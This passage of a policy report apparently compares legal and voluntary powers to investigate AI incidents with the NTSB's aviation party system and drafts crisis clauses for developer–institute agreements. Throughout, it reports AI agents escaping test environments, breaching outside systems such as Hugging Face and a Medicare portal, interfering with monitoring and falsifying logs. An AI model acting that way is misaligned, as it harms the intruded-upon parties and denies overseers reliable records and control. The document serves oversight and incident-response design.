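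On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands. The FTC is the only body covered here known to have used compulsion to question company staff about AI safety. Executives can explain decisions, but the people who can explain a log usually work several levels below them.

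The FTC's demands have weaknesses as a way to investigate a model's failure. They came three months after the Hugging Face breach, so some records may already be gone. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, so to bring a consumer protection case, the FTC would have to connect the attack to something the public bought or was told. The demands, as reported, also don't give the agency a model to run.

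The FTC doesn't depend on developers' goodwill, but its chairman also co-chairs the White House task force that negotiates with them. Axios's source also said the agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. If these include evaluators such as METR, developers may become more careful about what they show evaluators, whose notes could be used in a lawsuit against the developers.

### What the laws leave out

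| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FTC demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Same incidents, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | None |
| Evidence preservation | Incident documentation for five years under the code | No general duty for incident evidence | No general duty, though new rules may add one | Relevant records, once the company receives the demand |
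| Access to staff | None under Article 92 | Protects some staff who come forward | Three named contacts | Compelled testimony |
| Access to the model | Yes, including source code | None | None | None reported |
| Publication | No duty to publish incident reports | Confidential, with an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Confidential, with an anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Mostly if the agency sues or settles |
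| Independent investigation | Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model | None | None | By the agency's own staff, on consumer protection |

The laws help investigators most after a disaster and least after an escape that did no harm. All three reporting laws define an incident mainly by its damage, while the federal definition of a control incident depends on what the agent did. An agreement could use the federal definition and require notice of an escape the same week, when the evidence is fresh and the company has less to fear from a lawsuit. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that Congress could create a reporting regime to prevent them. If so, the most useful records would be network settings and access permissions, which neither state's short report form requires.

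Notice also needs to reach the right person. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. New York's named contacts would help officials reach a developer, but wouldn't help a developer find the right official in another country. A developer and a government could solve this by exchanging phone numbers in an agreement.

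An agreement also makes it easier for investigators to interview engineers. The FTC can force an executive to testify, but a witness accompanied by a lawyer will answer only what is asked. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR's team had their employer's permission. An agreement could also include the developer's advance consent to publication, which Ofcom lacked in the Grok case.

An agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta's refusal to sign the EU code shows that a large developer may decline. An agreement between a government and a developer also cannot reliably give an employee the right to sue after a dismissal. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of any incident, and neither do the two state laws. A developer could agree to such an investigation, but only a law could guarantee that it happens if the developer later changes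 its mind.

Under a provision at the end of SB 53, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A badly written confidentiality clause in a contract with the US institute might therefore weaken the developer's duty to report to California. A memorandum of understanding carries less risk because it is usually not a contract.

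SB 53 could also give federal guidance some legal force. The emergency office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses to follow that document instead breaks state law if it then fails to do so. New York has adopted the same mechanism and also asks for copies of the federal reports. October's ten federal practices are voluntary, but a future version with firm deadlines could become enforceable under California law against any company that opted in.

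### Britain's plans

The British powers that Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office used against X would not cover an agent that escaped a developer's test without touching personal data or a regulated service.

The inspection clause that the government tabled in October would start to fill this gap. It would be the closest British counterpart to Article 92, and might go further if "inspect" covers records and premises as well as models. With the planned reporting duty on operators of critical national infrastructure, officials could learn of an accident from the victim and then inspect the developer. But if an agent escaped and there was no victim, its developer would still decide whether to tell anyone.

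Ministers would have to choose who carries out the inspections. The UK institute has the specialists, but it is not a regulator, and developers have shared unreleased models with it partly on that basis. If it gained inspection powers, a company might send lawyers to meetings that its researchers used to attend. Giving the powers to another body, with the institute's staff as advisers, would protect the testing relationship, but a second organisation would then have to learn how these models work.

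The clause would mainly target American companies with most of their evidence in the United States. The EU faces the same problem and relies on its large market and its fines, but Britain's market is smaller. Like a binding contract, a statutory demand would at least give a company a legal reason to refuse an informal White House request such as September's. If Washington issued a legal order instead, the company would have to break either British or American law.

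## Party agreements in US aviation accident investigations

The people who best understand a failed aircraft work for the company that built it. American air accident investigators have dealt with this staffing problem for decades, and any inspector of AI companies would face it too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the more serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It brings the manufacturer's engineers into its investigations on signed conditions, and calls the organisation that sends them a party.

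The NTSB brings outside parties into its investigations mainly because it is small. According to its *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees to handle about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus 500 accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, Hall, who led the agency in the late 1990s, doubted that it could finish investigations on time without either outside specialists or a very significant increase in resources.

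### Engineers but not lawyers

The investigator-in-charge, the NTSB official who runs an inquiry, chooses the parties. Part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) limits the choice to organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can supply qualified technical people. After an airliner crash, these might be the airline, the aircraft and engine makers and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, has a right to take part. Where practicable, a company must not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident, but the NTSB can question those people as witnesses.

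Every representative of a private party signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which bars anyone who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers. Signatories also certify that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. The accompanying guidance excludes executives without relevant technical knowledge and, except in extremely rare circumstances, outside consultants. The NTSB justifies these restrictions by its need for technical expertise, but they also make engineers more likely to admit that a part looks wrong, because their company's lawyer isn't present.

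Lawyers may still attend interviews. A witness can bring one representative, who may be an attorney. The representative may not add to the testimony or argue for the interests of the witness's employer, and an investigator can remove one who does.

### Who directs the work and who writes the findings

At the start of a major investigation, the investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each led by an NTSB employee and responsible for one aspect of the accident. The parties' engineers join the groups that need them and take instructions from the group's leader. They must pass on everything they learn and may not withhold anything relevant. Each party also names a coordinator, who must be senior enough to answer requests with little need for approval. Under the same rule, a frontier developer could not send a junior liaison officer to a government inquiry as its coordinator.

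Before group members leave the site, they all sign the same set of notes. If they can't resolve a dispute, the dissenter signs anyway and writes the objection next to the disputed passage. The group's leader then drafts a factual report and shows it to the members for comment, but doesn't need their agreement. A manufacturer's engineer who plays down a defect therefore does so in front of the airline's engineers, who have a strong incentive to notice.

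Parties take a direct part only in the fact-finding. NTSB staff do the analysis and draft the final report. The agency's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, then vote on the probable cause, according to an agency guide for companies (NTSB, 2024). A party may submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations in writing. It should send copies to the other parties, and the NTSB puts the submission in the public file, where anyone can compare it with the official conclusion. By contrast, when METR's researchers studied the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI commented privately on the emphasis and tone of their draft.

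A party may not release information from the investigation before the NTSB does, or offer opinions on the cause before the final report. It can share facts with employees who need them to fix a safety problem, but it must tell the investigator-in-charge about a planned improvement before making it. The investigator must also approve any notice to customers about the investigation. The NTSB argues that speaking "with one voice" makes an inquiry more credible.

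Companies also investigate themselves after an accident. A 2017 rule requires a party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident to tell the NTSB and hand over its findings, marking any passages it considers legally privileged. Boeing, General Electric and others worried that the draft rule would delay safety improvements. In NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the agency replied that it did not intend to prevent such reviews and only wanted to know about them.

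The NTSB's guidance describes taking part in an investigation as a privilege, and the agency can suspend or remove a party that disobeys instructions, withholds information or disrupts the inquiry. United Airlines wanted a third party, such as a federal judge, to hold a hearing before any removal. The NTSB refused, arguing that removal does not deprive a company of a significant property interest, that it is a last resort that is rarely needed, and that no single procedure would suit every case.

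### The powers behind the form

A manufacturer that declines to become a party still can't withhold evidence from the NTSB. Investigators may enter the accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, and question anyone who knows something relevant. They can issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The NTSB alone decides how and when to test the evidence, and its investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies except where officials suspect a crime.

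After an accident that requires notifying the NTSB, the aircraft's operator must keep the wreckage and all recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. It must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the NTSB allows otherwise. These duties apply even if no one requests the evidence. Fines are too small to be the reason companies comply. In 2022 the maximum civil penalty for breaking several of the investigation laws was $1,850.

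Trade secrets get weaker protection than they would under a federal research contract. A company marks each confidential page, and the NTSB must give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment before publishing. But the law lets the agency publish anyway if it needs the information to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or the probable cause.

Another statute protects the companies by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages arising from the accident. A manufacturer's engineers can therefore help the investigation without worrying that its findings will be read to a jury. Partly because the report can't be used as evidence, AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* advises anyone implicated in a crash to run a parallel investigation with legal counsel. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, which the form warns may be used in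 litigation. Signatories also promise that their company will not later claim privilege over information it received through the inquiry.

### Tesla's removal in 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X hit a concrete lane divider in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. Autopilot, Tesla's system for handling some driving tasks, was on. The NTSB investigates selected road accidents under the same party rules, and it made Tesla a party because the company had built the car and could supply qualified technical staff.

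Tesla soon published data from the crash, and on 1 April an NTSB spokesman said the agency was unhappy about this. The next day Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the NTSB was only "an advisory body" and that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately, according to a timeline in Fortune (2018). The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, explained the rules to Musk by phone on 6 April, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April the company issued another statement without telling the NTSB. BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Has Been Kicked Off An Investigation Into A Fatal Crash* reports that Tesla had said Huang was likely at fault.

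Sumwalt told Musk on 11 April that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation. He confirmed this the next day in a letter (NTSB, 2018), which describes Tesla's statement as incomplete and speculative about the cause. Tesla said that it had withdrawn. According to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*, Tesla objected that the agreement stopped it from releasing information about Autopilot, a restriction it thought harmed public safety. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Tesla acted to pre-empt its removal.

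Tesla could no longer see what investigators were finding or take part in the groups that wrote the factual record. *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018) reports that the company remained a party to two other NTSB investigations of crashes involving its cars, and that the agency still expected it to answer requests for data. A company that is no longer a party is also free to talk publicly, so a manufacturer that mainly wants to influence the public's view of an accident may gain more than it loses from removal.

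The quarrel does not seem to have seriously harmed the investigation. In February 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car towards the divider because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him and he relied too much on the system. This conclusion criticised both the product and the driver, which Tesla's statement had not done. Investigators might have finished sooner if Tesla's engineers had taken part, but there is no way to check.

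### The sanctions on Boeing in 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. In March the NTSB reminded the company in writing to protect investigative information.

On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, the senior vice president for quality at Boeing's airliner division, briefed reporters on improvements in the company's factories, gave them unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about possible causes. The NTSB learned about the briefing afterwards and asked for a transcript. In a letter to Boeing's chief executive (NTSB, 2024), the agency complained that some of the released information was either inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. Boeing should have given the NTSB any accurate information that was new to the investigators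 before sharing it with reporters. Lund had also presented the inquiry as a search for the individual responsible for the work on the door plug, although the NTSB does not assign blame to individuals.

The NTSB considered removing Boeing as a party, but instead kept it on with the same duties and cut off its access to the information the NTSB was producing. Boeing could not question other participants at the public hearing in August, and the agency said it would subpoena company witnesses to appear. NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the agency would give details of the breach to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating Boeing over an earlier agreement to avoid prosecution. This was probably the most worrying part for the company. Boeing said it deeply regretted some of its comments, which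 it had intended "to make clear our responsibility in the accident", according to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*.

This sanction was better designed than the one imposed on Tesla, because Boeing still had to answer questions and keep quiet but no longer got anything in return. Nothing suggests that it harmed the inquiry. The hearing went ahead, and in June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

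Missing records harmed the investigation more than the briefing did. Boeing could not find any documents showing who removed and reinstalled the door plug in September 2023, and its factory had overwritten that month's security footage because it kept recordings for only 30 days. The duty to preserve evidence starts with the accident, and a subpoena can't recover records that nobody made or kept. AI developers that delete customer conversations on a similar schedule could also leave investigators without the records they need.

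### The argument over conflicts of interest

In 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded off the coast of New York, and investigators suspected that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies proving or disproving that theory. It had studied the same kind of problem in military versions of the 747, but the NTSB learned of that study only later. Hall asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to examine how the agency investigated accidents. Salon (1999) criticised the party system for letting the people with the largest potential financial liabilities for a crash help determine its cause.

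Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Safety in the Skies* that the party process worked well in most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that might jeopardise, or appear to jeopardise, the integrity of an investigation. They recommended keeping and strengthening it. They were at least as worried about the NTSB, which they found short of training, equipment and facilities. Flight International reported that the study also called the NTSB "insular" for not using experts in other agencies and universities, while Hall blamed the White House budget office for ignoring his requests for more investigators.

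The conflict of interest is worse when investigators lack expertise. A group for the families of air disaster victims concluded from the study in *The Book Shelf* that parties do not always volunteer information, so investigators have to ask the right question and recognise whether the answer is right. An agency that knows less than the manufacturer cannot do that reliably. The Boeing study on the 747 is a good example, since it was withheld even though the rules already forbade this.

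RAND's proposed reforms included letting non-parties, such as claimants, petition the NTSB to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit turns up new evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) still listed the agency's heavy reliance on experts with a vested interest as an issue for Congress, and noted proposals to use government laboratories and universities instead. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that judges cannot review the NTSB's findings on probable cause. Green and Pounian, two lawyers who represent victims, objected in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial* (2016) that potential defendants take part in investigations while victims cannot, and that victims now had no independent review either.

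The NTSB responded most fully to concerns about conflicts of interest when it revised its rules in 2017. A family organisation had asked for places in investigations to counter the perception of such a conflict. The NTSB replied that families' representatives were not technical experts as it understood the term. It also said the process had no conflict of interest because investigations are factual and have no legal consequences, and because parties help to gather facts while the agency alone determines the cause.

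That answer is too confident. Keeping companies out of the analysis is a real safeguard, but whoever collects the facts influences what there is to analyse. RAND's view, that the conflict is real and usually manageable, fits the record better. Congress has also allowed the agency, under the U.S. Code's *National Transportation Safety Board* chapter, to set up a special board of inquiry for an air accident that raises a substantial question about public safety. The president appoints two of the board's three members from outside the agency, and the law sets conflict-of-interest conditions for them.

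### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has also tried investigating accidents without compulsory powers. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to examine major cybersecurity incidents. The Department of Homeland Security appointed its members from government and the technology industry. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies that agreed to talk.

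In the summer of 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed the breach with Microsoft's cooperation and took evidence from 20 organisations. The board's industry members helped write its conclusions, which parties to an NTSB investigation may not do, so conflicts of interest mattered more than in NTSB investigations. Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, worked at Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and recused herself.

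The board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving a probable explanation of the theft on its website for months after realising it lacked evidence for that explanation. Microsoft corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The case shows that a voluntary inquiry can reach harsh conclusions, at least about a company that sells a lot of software to the government and wants to look cooperative. The board also had help from a victim, the State Department, which had discovered the intrusion in its own logs.

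In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The NTSB has a firmer legal basis, and its members serve fixed five-year terms. Even so, President Trump removed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, though the agency went on investigating.

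### What carries over to AI

The party system depends on the NTSB's compulsory powers, and the American and British AI institutes have none. The NTSB could expel Tesla and continue its investigation. If the UK institute expelled Anthropic from an inquiry for talking to the press, the inquiry would lose the logs, the model and the engineers, while Anthropic would lose access to a file consisting mostly of its own records. The threat of expulsion would have some force only if the file held something the company lacked, such as Hugging Face's record of the July intrusion. The European Commission's power to evaluate models, and the inspection power that British ministers proposed in October, are closer to the powers that back the NTSB's party agreement.

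A developer could accept many of the other rules simply by signing them, and crisis clauses modelled on them could be added to the existing memoranda. Engineers could take part without lawyers, under a government investigator's direction. The company could argue its case in a public written submission instead of editing the investigators' draft. A rule on internal reviews would have covered CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI after the breach, although OpenAI might have claimed privilege over parts of it.

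AI inquiries could also use several parties to check one another. In the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in September, the developer, its evaluation partner and the victims each held part of the record. If engineers from all of them signed the same notes, one company would find it harder to leave out its own mistakes. But AI has no counterpart to the pilots' unions, which take part in investigations on behalf of the people an airline might prefer to blame. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes that gap look bigger than it would have a year earlier.

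Some terms need legislation. A contract between a developer and an institute can't stop a third party who never signed it from using the institute's report in a lawsuit. NIST also can't promise to publish a trade secret that explains a failure if the research contract statute forbids it. Congress barred the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits and let the agency publish such secrets. A company has more reason to accept publication if the report can't be used against it in court.

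The NTSB's restriction on what parties can disclose suits AI incidents less well. Aircraft accident investigators usually have time for an orderly inquiry because the FAA can ground the fleet if the fault looks dangerous. Attackers may be able to exploit a flaw in a widely used AI model within hours, and other developers' models may have the same flaw. Musk's complaint that the rules delay safety information would therefore carry more weight for AI, even if Tesla mostly used its freedom to release information to blame a driver. The White House task force also told AI companies in October to be fully transparent with the public immediately, which a developer could not do while obeying the NTSB's rules.

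Physical evidence makes the NTSB's work easier too. The government holds the wreckage, and the manufacturer can't alter it from its offices. A developer keeps its logs on its own servers, and in the Hugging Face case the agents had falsified some of them. An institute would need its own early copy of the logs and enough specialists to check them, or it would repeat the NTSB's experience with the 747 study. The US institute would struggle to meet those needs on its small budget.

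Approving aircraft is also the FAA's job rather than the NTSB's, which is why the NTSB could criticise both Boeing and the FAA's oversight of it in the door-plug case. If a model failed after the UK institute had tested it, and the institute led the inquiry, it might have to investigate whether its own testers had missed the fault. The institute's staff could supply expertise, much as the FAA does as a party, but somebody else should write the findings.

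Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes the country where an accident happens responsible for the investigation. If an American-built airliner crashes in Britain, British investigators lead, while the NTSB takes part and may bring technical advisers, who work under its supervision. No equivalent treaty covers AI. If an American model caused an accident in Britain, Britain and the United States would have to agree on who was in charge while the logs were still in California. In September 2026, the two governments could not agree on who should test a model first.

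## Crisis clauses that could be added

When an airliner crashes, the investigators and the manufacturer already know the terms they will work under. In the five AI cases of 2026, only the regulators who pursued X over Grok knew their terms in advance, and those terms came from statute.

| Case | Staff | Data | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | In advance: regulators' own staff | In advance: legal powers to demand records | In advance: Ofcom generally needs X's consent | In advance: regulators don't need X's goodwill |
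| ChatGPT and Tumbler Ridge | Improvised: ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team | Improvised: access to "protocols". Never, as far as is known: the flagged messages | Never settled in public | Improvised: an institute in the minister's own department |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Improvised: nine OpenAI researchers answered questions | Improvised: about 1,300 transcripts. Never: a chance to run the main model | Improvised: OpenAI could redact | Improvised: OpenAI set the scope |
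| UK institute's own test | In advance: the institute's staff ran the test | Improvised: sharing transcripts with Anthropic and METR | Improvised: each side published its own study | Improvised: a METR review, still at the handover stage after 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's October disclosures | Never: no outside investigator announced | Improvised: the FTC demanded documents afterwards | Improvised: Anthropic chose what to withhold | Never: Anthropic investigated itself |

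Whenever investigators relied on a company's consent, the two sides worked out most of the terms after the failure. The unpublished testing agreements may set more terms in advance, but nothing either side did in 2026 suggests that they do.

### Published proposals

The most detailed list comes from GovAI, a research organisation whose brief of 18 September, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

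1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
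7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

A developer could accept most of these clauses by signing an agreement. The safe harbour is the exception, because an institute cannot promise what a court or prosecutor will do.

Other proposals also look mainly to government. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, finds deep flaws in the developers' cybersecurity and in AI oversight structures. A university summary of the commentary, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*, lists remedies that include enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of testing breaches and stronger evaluation mandates. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants an inquiry into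 systemic failures that could lead to regulation. Congress could issue subpoenas, which the institutes cannot, but a congressional investigation would be a poor way to examine a single failure within days.

Work on emergency preparedness predates the summer's breaches. CNAS (2025), a think tank, treated incident response as one of three key capacities for governments, along with situational awareness and policy agility. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, reported on a closed-door session about AI incidents and urged governments to strengthen existing institutions so they can investigate incidents before they become crises. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had argued that incident reporting would let officials coordinate a fast response first and look for root causes afterwards. The clauses below follow that order. Their wording is illustrative, and no institute or developer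 has endorsed it.

### The first two days

> *Trigger.* These terms apply once the developer or the institute declares that one of the following has probably happened: an agent acted without instruction on a system outside the developer's control; an agent interfered with monitoring or logs; or a deployed model contributed to a death, a serious injury or the failure of an essential service. Either side may make this declaration without the other's consent, and doing so is not an admission of fault.

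The developer should give its security team the power to declare, because people running a test usually have reasons to let it finish. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. At the UK institute, the security team's alert led to a declaration the same morning, and the institute also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

If every control incident triggered an inquiry, the US institute would have little time for other work. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cite revelations that hundreds of escapes, and possibly "tens of thousands", may have gone undetected at OpenAI for months. The wording above therefore excludes cases where an agent breaks a rule inside its test environment but gets no further. The developer could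 log these events and send the institute a list every quarter. GovAI would probably find this too lenient on near misses. The clause also wouldn't cover Grok's images, which are better left to regulators with powers over X.

> *Notice.* The developer will notify both institutes' duty officers, and anyone whose systems the agent entered, within 24 hours after a member of its staff first has reason to suspect such an event. The first notice need only give the date, the model, what is known and a person to call. The developer will screen its agents' logs at least once a week.

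A weekly screen might have found Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest a similar two-step approach for cases where fast reporting would get in the way of repairs, with a simple notice first and the full report after the event. Notice should also reach less well-known victims. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service.

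Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case. Starting the clock when a person suspects an incident is fair to companies, but it rewards a company that leaves all its alerts to software. Starting it at every automated flag would be unworkable, since the first stage of Anthropic's September scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. One compromise is to treat the most severe flags as read after three days, whether or not anybody has read them. Hoefer also reports that the White House task force has put Emil Michael in charge of designing a federal process for reports, so the American duty officer may work outside the institute.

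> *Preservation.* From the declaration, the developer will stop routine deletion of prompts, transcripts, tool and network records, and staff messages about the event. It will keep the model version in a state investigators can run. Within 48 hours, it will give a sealed copy of the records to a custodian both sides have already named.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows why "keep the logs" would be too vague. OpenAI kept its research prototype, but in a form that the visitors could not run. The transcripts had no times for individual actions. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available, so they estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity because the agents' software environments had been reset. Preservation terms should therefore list the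 required fields, including times and which agent made each outside connection. A victim with an address and a time could then find out whose agent had connected, which is the aim of GovAI's fourth recommendation.

A clause cannot preserve data that the developer never stored, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores nothing. Keeping a dangerous model in working order is also a security risk, so the custodian should hold only the records, while the model stays on the developer's most secure machines.

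### Engineers and records

> *Engineers on call.* The developer will name four engineers who can explain its logs, models and agent software, and will make two of them available within 12 hours of a declaration. During the inquiry, they will take instructions from the lead investigator. Company lawyers will not attend working sessions, though anyone being formally interviewed may bring one representative. The developer will not punish anyone, during the inquiry or later, for what they tell the investigators in good faith.

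The nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR's team were helpful, but they were volunteers at a busy time, and the company chose to allow it. The clause's last sentence addresses the worry that Tomek Korbak's dismissal raised among people who talk to evaluators. Engineers might have no right to enforce that promise, but the developer can largely fix this by also writing it into their employment contracts. An engineer could then sue on the contract, though only after losing the job and at some expense.

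Records should come in stages, so that the most sensitive material leaves the company last and only when the investigators need it.

> *Access.* The developer will provide the records below by the times shown. The parties will sign a data sharing agreement now, so that it is in force when these terms take effect.

| Deadline after declaration | Records | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Model version, system prompt, settings, recent changes, and the affected sessions with names removed | The institute's inquiry team |
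| 7 days | Full transcripts with reasoning traces, filter logs, earlier alerts and staff messages about them, and the means to run the model | Named investigators, on the developer's premises if it prefers |
| 30 days | Training records that bear on the behaviour, and similar sessions from other customers | Named investigators, after the lead investigator gives written reasons |

Arnold and Llerena list questions left open after the breach, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures the prompts created, and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. The records due in the first week would answer most of these. Training records would help answer the remaining question of how the behaviour arose. OpenAI kept that question outside METR's scope. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases,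 but the team could not follow this up.

Companies will resist the last row most, because training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Personal data is a different problem, since removing names does little to hide the identity of someone who has described their illness or employer to a chatbot. Investigators should start with the sessions in which the failure happened and open others only if a search shows the same behaviour.

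### Publication and control

> *Publication.* The institute will publish its findings within 90 days of the declaration. The developer will have ten working days to propose redactions of trade secrets, personal data and flaws that attackers could still exploit. It may not edit conclusions, emphasis or tone, but may attach a reply. The report will mark each redaction, and the lead investigator will state whether any hides something important. If the institute does not publish on time, the developer may release the draft.

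The best part of this clause, the statement at the top of the report about redactions, comes from METR's arrangement with OpenAI. The rest of the clause goes further than OpenAI did. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that investigators may publicise some findings, such as those on potentially catastrophic risks, while nondisclosure agreements restrict what else they can discuss.

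The last sentence of the clause lets a company release the report itself, which partly addresses orders like the one that reportedly stopped the US institute from publishing evaluations. A company might do this if the inquiry has cleared it or if it wants to settle rumours, but one with an embarrassing report will keep quiet. The report should also include the developer's repair plan, with a check by the institute six months later, as GovAI's seventh recommendation implies.

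> *Independence.* The institute will choose the lead investigator from a list both sides agreed on beforehand, and will pay the team. The developer may supply free computing if the report states its value. Only the lead investigator may change the scope or findings, and the report will disclose any attempt by the developer or a government official to do so. If the institute tested or ran the model, the lead investigator will come from outside the institute.

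After their failures, OpenAI and the UK institute each set an investigation scope that left out their own management. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the company's work. The clause would give these researchers a standing appointment, so they would not need an invitation.

The rule about earlier testing would often apply, because testing new models is the institutes' main job. That leaves few candidates, and even METR has ties to OpenAI. Retired accident investigators, university researchers and staff from a third country's institute could fill some places, with the institute's testers as advisers. An institute can't bind a president or a minister by signing an agreement. Requiring the report to disclose interference is a weaker protection than forbidding it, but the lead investigator can carry out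 that requirement.

> *Use of information.* The institute will use what it receives to find the causes of the incident and prevent it from happening again. It will not give the material to litigants, or to regulators or prosecutors for a case against the developer, unless the law requires it, there is evidence of deliberate crime, or life is in danger. This clause does not reduce any duty to report to another authority.

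The task force's description of Anthropic's false filings as "fraudulent" shows why a company would ask for this clause. Its last sentence protects state reporting duties, since California's law gives way to conflicting terms in some federal contracts. But a court can override the promise. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbour provisions in regulation, similar to the statutory protection for air accident reports. Until a legislature acts, the institute should tell engineers plainly that what they say might be used in court.

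### The other government, withdrawal and drills

> *Second country.* If an event causes damage in both countries, the developer will give both institutes the same notice and access at the same time. Each institute will lead on the damage in its own country, and both will work from the same set of records. If one government asks the developer to delay or refuse access, the developer will tell the other country's institute within one day.

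Under this clause, the UK institute would have learned of September's White House request from the companies instead of from Politico. A legal order could still stop the sharing, and might forbid the developer from mentioning the order. Arnold and Llerena favour sharing selected incident information among allies. They point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so a later version of the clause could include the EU.

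> *Withdrawal.* Either side may leave on 60 days' notice. A developer that gives notice after a declaration must still meet its duties on preservation, access and publication for that event.

A developer is most likely to want to leave when an inquiry is going badly, and this clause has little force by itself in a non-binding memorandum. The sealed copy gives it some, because the developer can sign an ordinary binding contract with the custodian, as software companies do when they deposit source code to protect a customer. The custodian would then have to release the records to the lead investigator even if the developer had since changed its mind.

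> *Rehearsal.* The parties will hold two drills a year, at least one of them unannounced and outside office hours. They will publish how long it took to reach an engineer and deliver the first records.

A joint version of the drills that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would have exposed the kind of mistake that sent OpenAI's warning to a public inbox in Australia. It would also test the governments. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, for example, would show whether the depleted US institute can be reached at that hour. The cost is modest, but engineers will resent the drills, and the parties may start choosing easy scenarios. Having the two institutes take turns writing the scenarios would help keep them difficult.

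### An invented Friday night

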